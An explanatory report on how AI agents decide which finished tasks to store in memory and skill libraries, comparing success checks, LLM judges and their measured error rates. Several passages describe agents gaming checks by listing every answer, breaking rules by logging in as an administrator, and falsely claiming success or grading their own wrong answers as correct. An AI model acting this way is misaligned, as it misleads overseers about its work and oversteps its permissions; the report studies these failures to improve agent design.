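# Storing what worked: outcome-based admission to AI agents' memory and skill libraries

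## How an agent turns finished tasks into memory

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as opening a web page, running code or sending a message, and reading the results. Many agents save something from the tasks they finish, as text or code, and give it back to the model when a similar task comes up. Not everything an agent does is worth repeating, so designers need a rule for what to keep. A very common rule is outcome-based admission, which means keeping an attempt if the task succeeded, however the agent went about it.

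Early examples are Voyager (2023), which saved working programs for the computer game Minecraft, and Agent Workflow Memory (2024), which saved routines for using websites. The field has grown quickly since. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) covers 124 papers on or related to stored procedures that change as an agent gains experience. Two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

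### How an agent with a fixed model can learn

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write an agent's choice at each step as a function of three inputs:

a = π(o, m, Q)

Here a is the action, o is what the agent currently observes, Q is the task, and m is whatever the system has fetched from memory. The function π is the agent's policy, which here means the language model and the code around it. The policy includes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which usually don't change while the agent works. But m can change from one task to the next, and a different m can lead to a different action even when the weights and the observation are the same.

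Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to an agent with four parts that experience can change (model, memory, tools and workflow). After each task, an update function revises some of these parts using the trajectory and the feedback on it. If the agent's weights are frozen, the update changes the memory and leaves the model as it was.

The effect can be large. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts on its finished tasks and from later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only retrieve from a fixed set of documents. The memory entries remained useful when a different model used them, which is good evidence that what the agent learned was stored in the memory. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional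 Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports that mean score rose from 28.3% to 44.5% over 1,018 queries in five domains, also with an unchanged model.

Agent memory is text or code that is stored outside the model's weights and supplied to the model on later tasks. A skill library is an agent memory whose entries are reusable procedures, written as code or plain instructions. In *SoK*, a review of such libraries, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) say a skill has four components: a condition for when it applies, the procedure itself, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface that lets an agent call it. They say a skill differs from an ordinary memory of events roughly as knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true.

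Both kinds of store are built from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including what the agent observed and did, in order, and how the attempt ended. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes the model's reasoning and any intermediate results. The guide distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent's record may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

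### The loop from attempt to reuse

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working imitations of common kinds of website and 812 tasks for agents to attempt on them. In one task, a customer of the web shop asks when they last bought shampoo.

In a sensible attempt, the agent opens the customer's account and the list of past orders, then checks the orders one by one, newest first, until it finds shampoo. It answers with the date of that order. The trajectory includes every page it saw and every click it made.

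A success check then labels the finished task a success or a failure. WebArena stores a correct answer for each question of this type and compares the agent's answer with it in one of three ways. The check may require an exact match, require only that the agent's answer contain the correct one, or use a language model to decide whether the two mean the same thing, which helps when "2h58min" and "2:58" should both pass. For tasks that change something, such as posting a message, a program inspects the site's pages or its database instead. Outside a benchmark, requests from real customers have no stored correct answer, so the label has to come from a signal from the environment (such as software tests passing), a user's reaction, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the attempt.

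A raw trajectory is long and full of details that will never recur, so most systems extract something shorter from it. For the shampoo question, the extract might be a workflow, a routine with placeholders for the specific values: to find the last purchase of {product}, open the order history, open each order from newest to oldest, stop at the first that contains {product}, and report its date. The format varies. *REM* (2026), a memory for coding agents, turns each trajectory into one document with parts for locating, understanding and fixing the fault and verifying the fix. In Hermes, an agent program that Nous Research's *Skills System* documents, an entry is a text file with sections on when to use the skill, the procedure, known pitfalls and how to confirm that it worked. Some systems skip extraction and store the task and the agent's whole output as a pair.

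The system then stores the entry with a description it can use to find it later. Li treats this step as the most important boundary in a skill's lifecycle. Agents can easily generate many plausible candidates, and the library improves only if something filters them before they are stored.

Some days later the same customer asks when they last bought toothpaste. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to retrieve the right entry. A text encoder turns the new question into a list of numbers, the system compares that list with the ones for past tasks, and the closest records (between one and four in the paper's experiments) go into the model's prompt as worked examples. In Hermes, the model instead gets a short list of skill names and descriptions and loads a full file only when it needs one.

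With the shampoo routine in its prompt, the agent can go straight to the order history. If the entry is code, the agent can run it. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output also tended to closely resemble the recorded output. They call this experience-following. The toothpaste attempt also produces a trajectory, which goes through the same check and may enter the same store, so a method stored once can lead to further entries.

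Commercial products now contain versions of this loop. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and curates its memory, either automatically or after a developer approves the changes.

### The admission rule

Write x for a task and τ for a trajectory that an agent produced on it. An admission rule is a function A that takes the two together and returns one of two values:

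A(x, τ) ∈ {store, discard}

If a system stores extracts, the rule decides whether each extract goes in. Xiong and colleagues use essentially this definition, with 1 for store and 0 for discard. In the two trivial cases, the rule either always discards, which leaves the memory as its designers first filled it, or always stores, which keeps every attempt, good or bad.

Storing every attempt can make an agent less accurate. In one experiment, an agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It answered 16.9% of the questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records, but only 13.0% when it stored every attempt. When it stored only attempts whose output matched the known correct answer, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The benefit depends on the task, as the differences were much smaller for an agent that classified network attacks: its accuracy was 60.3% with a fixed memory,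 60.0% when it stored everything, and 63.3% when it stored only correct attempts. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model by present standards. Still, both agents were most accurate when attempts were stored only if their results were correct, and this is a good part of the case for outcome-based admission.

To state the outcome-based rule exactly, let end(τ) be the end result of the trajectory: the final state of the environment, together with the agent's final answer if it gave one. A success check is a function C that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Outcome-based admission is then

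A(x, τ) = store if C(x, end(τ)) = 1, and discard otherwise.

The steps between the start and the end appear nowhere on the right-hand side. For any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ on the same task, therefore,

if end(τ₁) = end(τ₂), then A(x, τ₁) = A(x, τ₂).

An outcome-based rule always treats two attempts with the same end result the same way, regardless of the steps taken. Suppose one agent in the web shop opens every order from the newest down until it finds shampoo, while another glances at the first page of the list and guesses. If both answer with the same date and leave the shop in the same state, the rule stores both attempts or neither.

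A process check, by contrast, tests how the agent did the task. It compares the agent's steps with rules, evidence or sound reasoning, so it can distinguish two trajectories that end in the same state. Anthropic's guide sketches a grader for a customer-refund task that combines both kinds of check. The success check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The process check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less. An agent that paid a refund without verifying the customer's identity would fail the process check even if it passed the success check.

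Real systems don't fit these definitions exactly. Some of WebArena's programs inspect pages and databases at intermediate points of an attempt, so the route can occasionally affect the verdict. An LLM judge often receives the whole transcript, and the steps may influence it even when its instructions concern only the goal. These tests still count as success checks because they label whether the agent completed the task, but the implication above holds only approximately for them. Some agents have no separate check. Hermes, for example, instructs its model to save a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, found a working path after errors, or been corrected by the user. By default the model writes these files freely, but the owner can choose to require a person's approval.

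### Why designers test only the result

The plainest reason is that outcomes are cheaper to check than steps. A program can compare a date with a stored one, and Anthropic's guide lists speed, low price and reproducibility among the strengths of code-based checks. Judging steps has usually required people. The distinction between outcome-based and process-based feedback is older than agent memory and comes from work on training models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Every final answer was a whole number, so checking answers took only a string comparison. To label the steps, the researchers had human annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution. They discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems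 were ambiguous, which left 1,560 labelled solutions. Models trained on final answers alone got almost as many final answers right as models trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% wrong against 22.3%, in the simplest comparison).

A success check also works without a description of the right method, which often nobody has. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), which trains web agents, judges attempts solely by whether the agent reached the final goal, because several different trajectories may succeed at the same web task. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes WebArena's standard in the same way. An agent can reach the shampoo order through the search box, the order list, an old confirmation message or other routes, and a designer could not list every acceptable one.

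This leaves the agent free to find methods its designers did not think of. Anthropic's guide reports that tests that require specific tool calls in a set order are too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches nobody anticipated, and it recommends grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for coding agents, though its "outcome-based" judge is still meant to consider whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely. This freedom matters even more for a memory than for a test, because a new and better method, once stored, can help with every similar task afterwards.

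Another reason to hide the agent's steps from the grader is that a grader cannot be misled by a justification it never reads. In Anthropic's managed agents, a separate grader scores the output in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning cannot influence the score. Anthropic uses this grader to send unsatisfactory work back for another try and does not present it as a filter for memory, but the same argument applies to grading what enters memory.

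Most of this advice, however, comes from people who were designing evaluations, where only the score is kept at the end, whereas a memory keeps the path the agent took. The success check tests the date of a shampoo order, but the memory stores a way of using the shop, which the agent will follow again for other products and perhaps for other customers. A rule that tests only the result can therefore admit steps that were never checked.

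The label may be wrong, as when an LLM judge accepts the date of a conditioner order. The agent may have taken a shortcut, such as listing every date in the order history to pass a check that only requires the correct date to appear somewhere in the answer. It may have broken a rule to get the right answer, for instance by logging in as an administrator to read the order table directly. It may have been lucky, like the agent that guessed from the first page. And if the agent rightly stopped because going on would have meant opening a stranger's account, it returned no date, so the run counts as a failure and never enters the store.

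## How Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory and their successors decide what to store

Voyager uses an almost pure form of outcome-based admission. After a program runs, a second language model checks the game state, and Voyager adds the program to its library if that model judges the task complete. Later systems store different things, and some test an entry before keeping it, but most still start from a success label.

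### Voyager

Minecraft is a game with no fixed goal, in which players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play it by writing programs. One use of the model, which they call the automatic curriculum, proposes the next task from the agent's inventory, surroundings and past record. A typical task is to mine three wood logs. The system then works through a loop:

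1. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt includes some basic functions (mine a block, craft an item, attack a creature) and the five stored skills that seem most relevant.
2. The system runs the function in the game. It collects messages about progress, for example that the agent needs seven more iron ingots to make a chestplate, and any errors from the code interpreter.
3. Another instance of GPT-4, the critic, decides whether the agent has completed the task. If not, it also suggests what to do.
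4. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the function using the old code, the messages, the errors and the critic's advice. If four rounds of code don't succeed, the system moves on to another task and may come back to this one later.
5. After a success, the smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function. The system stores the code under an embedding of that description, the list of numbers it uses for retrieval.

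The critic's full prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, contains the task, some general advice on how to do it, and the agent's current state: biome, time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and the contents of any chests. It leaves out the starting inventory. It also leaves out the program, the messages from the run and the interpreter's errors, though the model that writes the code gets all three. In the notation used earlier, the critic receives x and, from τ, only end(τ).

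So the critic has to infer what the agent did from the state of the world afterwards. In the worked examples in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it ate. But an agent already carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight would pass the zombie test without fighting. If the agent dies, the system revives it nearby with its inventory intact, so the critic's input may not show that it died. The critic also misses some successes. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

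The designers fitted the tasks to this check. They told the curriculum to avoid any task that would have to be confirmed by looking at the screen, such as placing four torches, and to avoid all building and trading tasks. They also told the code-writing model that the completeness check uses the final inventory.

They did tell that model to use the supplied functions for mining and crafting, keep its searches for blocks within a distance of 32, and check that it has the items it needs before using them. The critic can't enforce any of these rules about method because it never receives the code. For example, the appendix includes a library function that mines ten blocks of deepslate and equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one. It presumably passed because the agent had a pickaxe at the time, and it will probably fail if an agent reuses it without one.

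Removing the critic cut the number of different items that the agent discovered by 73%, a bigger drop than removing any other type of feedback caused. But the critic also gives advice on repairs and determines when the agent moves on to a new task, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the decision to move on or try again. The result is good evidence that an agent needs to know whether it has succeeded, but it doesn't show how much harm unfiltered failures would have done in the library.

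In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the library more directly by placing agents in a new world with an empty inventory and giving them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. AutoGPT, an open-source agent program, failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Voyager succeeded in eleven attempts without the library and all twelve with it, but the library made it faster. With it, Voyager needed an average of 18 rounds of prompting to make a golden sword instead of 30. Three attempts per task is a very small sample, but the AutoGPT result suggests that programs stored by one agent can be useful to a quite different one.

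### Agent Workflow Memory

Agent Workflow Memory, or AWM (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), applied the same idea to websites, storing text instead of programs. It has an offline version that learns from examples prepared in advance and an online version that learns from its own attempts as tasks arrive. The online version has no correct answers to learn from, so it relies on an LLM judge.

Let M_t be the memory when task t arrives, and let e_t be the agent's experience of the task, meaning the instruction together with the trajectory. The judge L gives the experience a label of 1 or 0. An extraction module I, which is also a language model, turns an experience into one or more workflows. The update is

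M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ I(e_t) if L(e_t) = 1, and M_{t+1} = M_t otherwise.

The agent then attempts the next task with the new memory in its prompt. Unlike Voyager's critic, this judge receives the whole experience, so the steps could influence its label. But it only judges whether the agent solved the task, and that binary label determines whether anything from the attempt is added to memory.

Wang and colleagues prompt the extraction module to find routines of at least two steps that many tasks share, and to replace the parts that vary with placeholders. For example, if the instruction is to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered, the module should extract only the smaller routine of searching for a product. A finished workflow describes its purpose and lists a series of steps. Each step contains a short description of the page, the reasoning behind the action and the action itself.

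Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On the map site, the agent first learned a routine for finding a place by its name. When a task asked for a place's zip code, the agent followed that routine for the first few steps and worked out the rest, and the whole sequence became a new workflow. Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect. It speeds up learning, but a bad step in an early workflow can end up in later ones, which are also stored as successes.

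AWM completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks using a 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best published agent that worked without human-written, site-specific help. BrowserGym had received each page in two formats and AWM in only one. When Wang and colleagues ran BrowserGym with AWM's page format, it completed 15.0%, so the gain from memory was probably larger than the 12-point difference between the first two figures. AWM also outperformed BrowserGym when no two tasks came from the same template (33.2% against 20.5% for BrowserGym with the matching format), so it was doing more than repeating near-identical tasks. On the map site, most of the learning happened within the first 40 or so tasks.

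These figures are now mainly historical. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, reran AWM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. It completed 36.3% of the tasks, against 32.7% for the same model with no memory, so the advantage had shrunk to 3.6 points. AWM also took slightly more steps per task than the plain agent (5.9 against 5.6), whereas with GPT-4 it had taken fewer. One likely reason is that a stronger model can already carry out many of the routines AWM would supply. AWM is still a common baseline, including for Hippo, a memory system from 2026.

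### What extraction leaves out

The workflow leaves out much of what someone would need from the trajectory to check how the agent did the task.

A sample workflow in the AWM paper, for the code-hosting site GitLab, shows how this happens. Its steps are to enter a repository's name in the search box, open the contributors page and send the user {ContributorDetails}. In the original attempt, the agent had to read that page and pick out the right details. The workflow replaces that work with a placeholder, so a later agent learns which links to click but not how to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

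Other material is removed before extraction begins. In their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues first deleted every step that had caused an execution error, then had a language model shorten the agent's reasoning at each step to one sentence. This cut the reasoning from 87.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 13.4 on average. They did this so that invalid actions and long, repetitive thoughts would not distract the agent later, but it also removes the false starts and most of the agent's reasons for acting as it did. Voyager's library similarly keeps the final program and not the failed versions that led to it.

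A careful attempt can still produce an unsafe routine. Suppose the agent in the shampoo example had first confirmed that the account belonged to the customer who was asking. If few other tasks included that step, a module that extracts commonly repeated actions might well leave it out. The stored routine would still find the right date, but agents that followed it would skip the confirmation.

Shortening what is stored does not always help much. Wang, Mao and colleagues compared AWM's extraction module with a simple rule that kept whole action sequences and removed only duplicates and invalid actions. On WebArena, the success rates were nearly identical, at 35.5% with the module and 35.6% with the rule, though the agent took slightly fewer steps per task with the module's workflows (5.9 against 6.3). On Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each step separately, the module did somewhat better,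 with 45.1% of steps correct against 43.4%.

Li argues that a library should at least keep its reason for admitting each entry, such as a trajectory, a test or a user's signal, so that someone can later revise or remove it. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) does something similar by linking every stored tip to its source trajectory.

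### Testing an entry before storing it

AWM stores workflows as text, so nobody can run them to see if they work. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which Wang, Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2025, stores Python functions instead and tests them before adding them to its library.

Like AWM, it first selects the attempts that an LLM judge rates as successful. A language model then writes functions that could replace parts of each attempt. In one example, an agent had to count the reviews containing the word "satisfied" in a shop's admin pages, and the model wrote one function to open the list of reviews and another to search it. The system rewrites the original attempt to call these functions and runs it again on the same task.

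There is a trap here. The original attempt ended by sending the user the answer, "2". If the rewritten version ended the same way, it would give the right answer even if both functions were broken. So the system removes any ordinary actions after the last call to a new function and has the agent finish the task itself. It stores the functions that were useful in this second run only if all of these hold:

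- the LLM judge again decides that the agent solved the task;
- the agent called at least one new function;
- every such call changed something on the website.

This filter is much stricter than AWM's. New functions passed on only 15.6% of turns, whereas AWM added workflows on 31.4%. ASI completed 40.4% of WebArena's tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four points more than AWM. Part of the gain probably came from the testing, but ASI also lets the agent call its skills directly as actions. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues put tested programs in the agent's memory as reference material only. The success rate was 4.2 points higher than with untested text, but this comparison changed the format from text to programs as well as adding testing.

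ASI's second run confirms that the functions work, but it doesn't check whether the agent should have taken those steps, because the same judge applies the same test to the result. It also requires a task that the agent can safely do twice. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a comparison of skill-learning methods, dropped the second run because its setting did not allow repeated attempts.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) goes further in generating its own practice by having an agent explore a website and propose short tasks for itself, such as identifying a pill by its colour and imprint. After each attempt, an LLM judge receives the task, the sequence of actions with screenshots, and feedback such as code results and visible changes to the site. If the judge considers the attempt successful, a language model converts it into a Python function. The system scans the function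 for common mistakes and then test-runs it, with a language model making up any inputs it needs.

SkillWeaver's entries retain more history than AWM's. Each function carries a log of earlier uses, and the log for the pill function records that the search button was ambiguous at first and that a more specific reference fixed this. The same function clicks "Agree and Continue" on the site's terms every time it runs. A user might be happy with that, but a decision from one attempt has become a fixed part of later ones.

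Zheng and colleagues report that the functions raised the success rate by 31.8% in relative terms on WebArena and by 39.8% on 57 tasks across four live websites. Functions written by a stronger agent raised a weaker agent's success rate by up to 54.3%, also in relative terms.

Some environments offer no way to confirm that a skill is correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *TDAG* with a travel-planning agent whose skill library they modelled on Voyager's. After finishing each part of a task, the agent stores a summary of how it did that part, then revises the summary as new tasks come in.

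### Systems that also learn from failures

ExpeL (2023), an early system like Voyager, stores trajectories from past tasks and retrieves them to help with new ones. Other systems have tried to use failed attempts too, since discarding them loses information about what doesn't work.

*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a memory of general strategies drawn from both successes and failures. An LLM judge labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The system then extracts a strategy worth repeating from a success, or a lesson about what to avoid from a failure. This isn't outcome-based admission under the definition given earlier, because failed attempts also lead to entries. But the label still determines whether a later agent sees a method as a recommendation or a warning. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the system will recommend the method that failed.

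Fang and colleagues at IBM Research make finer distinctions. Their system extracts a strategy tip from a clean success, a recovery tip from an attempt that hit an error and recovered, and an optimisation tip from an attempt that succeeded wastefully. For example, an agent might empty a shopping cart one item at a time when a single command would have cleared it. Both methods leave an empty cart, so an outcome-based rule would treat them alike, but this system examines the steps and can recommend the shorter method. The tips raised the share of scenarios completed on held-out tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, by up to 14.3 percentage points.

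However, checking the steps for efficiency is different from checking them for rule violations. A system that looks for wasted effort might even flag a required confirmation as a step to cut. Fang and colleagues also designed their system to work without success labels. When labels are missing, it infers the outcome from the agent's own comments on its progress, so the result depends on the agent's assessment of its own work.

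The table compares what these systems check and keep.

| System | Who judges success | What the judge receives | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | A separate GPT-4 critic | The task, general advice and the final state of the game | The program, under an embedding of its description |
| AWM, online | An LLM judge | The instruction and the trajectory | Text workflows with placeholders, from successes |
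| ASI | An LLM judge, before and after a second run | The instruction and the trajectory | Python functions that worked in the second run |
| SkillWeaver | An LLM judge, followed by tests of the code | The task, actions with screenshots, and feedback from the site | Python functions with a log of past uses |
| ReasoningBank | An LLM judge | The task and the attempt | Strategies from successes and lessons from failures |
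| Fang and colleagues | A benchmark's label if there is one, otherwise the system's own inference | The trajectory, including the agent's reasoning | Strategy, recovery and optimisation tips, linked to their source |
| TDAG | Nobody | Not applicable | Summaries of completed subtasks, revised over time |

### The case for filtering by success

Despite the many things that can go wrong, the evidence suggests that the success label is worth having. The size of the benefit varies a lot.

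Skills written by models are often no good, which is one reason to filter them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much skills help agents in fields ranging from science to office work, using a program to check each result. According to Jiang and colleagues, curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the models generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. They attribute the loss to advice that was wrong or too specific. Curated and self-generated skills differ in where they come from as well as in whether anyone has checked them, so checking alone may not account for the whole gap. But the result shows that a skill can look plausible and still be useless, which is a strong argument against storing whatever a model proposes.

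In a review of the wider literature, Li finds that libraries with some real test at the point of entry usually outperform libraries that accept every proposal. Li grades this finding between A and B on a four-level scale, where B requires at least one controlled study or a strong measurement. The most striking example is CoEvoSkills, a system from 2026 whose pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the component that checks new skills. (Scores on this benchmark are hard to compare between papers, because its set of tasks has changed; *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists the differences. The two CoEvoSkills figures come from the same paper.)

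Li warns that the evidence supports having some test instead of none, but doesn't show that a stricter test is always better, since a hard filter can throw out entries that are useful for rare tasks. Some systems run new skills on held-out tasks, while others use unit tests or check a skill against a written contract, so the finding supports testing an entry before storing it more strongly than it supports relying on a single success label. Most of these studies also measure a library by how many later tasks the agent completes, and an entry that gets the right result by an unacceptable route would improve that score.

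*Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests the success label more directly. Its system, CER, normally learns from every attempt, successful or not. It extracts general routines, much like AWM's workflows, and descriptions of web pages with their addresses and likely uses. In one experiment, CER learned only from the attempts that WebArena's own programs identified as successful, and its success rate rose from 31.4% to 33.5%.

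That is a gain of 2.1 points, or about 17 of the benchmark's 812 tasks, from a filter that uses the benchmark's own answers. A deployed agent has no such filter, and an LLM judge that makes mistakes would probably produce a smaller gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that failed attempts supply some misleading action sequences, but that the agent can usually pick out the useful entries on its own.

The benefit was far greater in Xiong and colleagues' experiment on patient records. This may be largely because the two systems store different things. The patient-record agent received past attempts as worked examples and tended to copy them, including their mistakes. CER gives its agent general routines and page descriptions, and a page description can be accurate even if the attempt that produced it failed.

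## How far a success label can be trusted

Outside a benchmark, the success label usually comes from an LLM judge, and these judges make mistakes. A failed attempt labeled a success is a false success, and outcome-based admission adds it to the library just as it would a real one. Even a correct label provides little information about any single step, because it covers the whole attempt.

### How many stored successes are failures

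The share of failures in a library depends on both the judge's errors and how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent makes 400 attempts and succeeds on 35% of them, and the judge passes 85% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The judge then passes 119 of the 140 successes and 52 of the 260 failures, so about 30% of the 171 entries added to the library come from failures.

Bayes' rule gives the result for any set of rates. Let p be the agent's success rate, s the share of successes that the judge passes, and f the share of failures that it passes. The share of admitted entries that are failures is then

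(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ps]

With the same judge (s = 85%, f = 20%), this share rises quickly as the tasks get harder:

| Attempts that succeed | Admitted entries that are failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 35% | 30% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 68% |

Once the success rate falls below about 19%, most entries in the library are failures. This is a problem because an agent has the most to gain from a good memory on hard tasks.

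Wrongly accepting failures lowers the library's accuracy more than wrongly rejecting successes does. At a success rate of 35%, halving f, the fraction of failures the judge accepts, from 20% to 10% would cut the share of failures in the library from 30% to 18%. If the judge instead accepted every success but still accepted 20% of failures, that share would fall only to 27%.

### Measured errors of LLM judges

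The 30% in the example is close to what researchers have measured for web agents. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts and compared those labels with the verdicts of twelve LLM judges. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the real successes, but only 69.8% of the attempts it passed were real successes. If a library had relied on this judge, about 30% of its entries would have been failures.

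Some of the judge's mistakes would have produced bad routines. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. A workflow extracted from this attempt would teach later agents to stop before checkout. In another case, the user wanted a product from the second row of a page, and the agent opened one from the first. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the product was in the second row, and the judge accepted this.

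The benchmarks' own programs were stricter than the judges. When they passed an attempt, they were right 83.8% of the time, but they passed only 55.9% of the real successes. For example, one program rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the stored answer was the name alone. The experts' labels aren't perfect either, since two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the attempts they both labelled.

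Newer judges can be more precise, but they may also reject many more successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same attempts, 32% of which had succeeded. Between 77% and 89% of the attempts that the ordinary generative judges passed were real successes. However, these judges passed only 35% to 65% of all the successes, so a library that used them would contain a lower share of failures but be much smaller.

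The results are far worse for agents that use skills on long office, science and programming tasks. In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a set of attempts with a success rate of about 23%. Of the attempts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed, 74% were failures. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 78%, so storing every attempt would have given a library with a slightly smaller share of failures. The benchmark left out tasks that agents always solved or never solved, which probably made judging harder. Han and colleagues also wrote instructions for a judging agent that could inspect the files, and refined them using its past mistakes. This reduced its false acceptances from 105 to 71, but two-thirds of the attempts it passed were still failures.

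A judge's error rates also depend on which agent it is judging. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three judges whether code patches from 35 agents had fixed reported bugs, and compared their verdicts with software test results. The judges saw the bug report and the patch but couldn't run the code. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. On the same bugs, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

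This is a correlation across agents, but it suggests that when a developer upgrades an agent, fewer attempts will fail and the judge will miss a larger share of the failures. It also means that developers can't safely reuse old measurements of a judge's errors. When Li used a judge's error rates on an old version of an agent to correct the judge's scores for the new version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

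The effect of task difficulty on these errors is less clear. The judges accepted failed patches more often for bugs that few agents could fix. On AgentRewardBench, judges did the opposite, accepting 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one had. The table above uses the same error rates at every level of difficulty, so it may understate the problem for hard coding tasks and overstate it for hard web tasks.

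### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent's claim to have finished the task can mislead a judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls such a claim a "false success" when the environment shows that the task isn't done. For example, an airline agent may announce a refund that isn't in the database. In this report, such a claim is a false success if the success check accepts it.

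Advani studied 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and wrongly claimed success in 616 (36%) of those failures. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked without checking that it had. But the agents succeeded in most conversations, so if a library stored every success and all 616 false claims, only 7% of its entries would be failures.

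False claims were much rarer in the telecoms conversations, at 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have prevented some false claims, but one domain isn't enough to establish the cause. In AppWorld, coding agents built on older models reported success in 75.8% of the failures for which they filed a status. Advani excluded agent designs that always reported success, because their reports couldn't distinguish success from failure.

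Five LLM judges had great difficulty telling false claims of success in tau2-bench from real successes. Advani scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. No judge exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even with the full task specification. The judges also rated honest admissions of failure as more likely to be failures than they rated false claims of success, which suggests that confident language influenced them.

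Language is probably only part of the explanation. Deleting the agent's final message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. In a randomised test on code patches, Li found that showing judges the agent's final message had no detectable effect on how many failures they accepted.

A simple classifier trained on word patterns did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. It could be a useful filter for a memory, but its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a developer would need some labelled examples from each new domain.

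### How self-grading inflates a memory

When there are no correct answers to check against, an agent often grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the agent stores these grades in memory and uses them later. In the paper's notation, entry i has a stored score Qᵢ and a true value Uᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bias of the grade is bᵢ = Qᵢ − Uᵢ.

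Models often gave full marks to their own wrong answers. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These percentages are values of f in the formula above. They aren't a ranking, because the conditions differed between models.

The paper's first theorem describes how inflated scores increase the influence of wrong entries. It defines the influence of an entry as

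influence(i) = π(i) × τ(Qᵢ)

Here π(i) is the probability that the system retrieves the entry, and τ(Qᵢ) is the weight the agent gives it after retrieval. The theorem compares a memory in which every wrong entry has its honest score of 0 with one in which every wrong entry has an inflated score b. Correct entries score 1 in both. The total influence of the wrong entries grows by a factor A, which is the product of a retrieval factor and a trust factor:

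A = A_ret × A_tr

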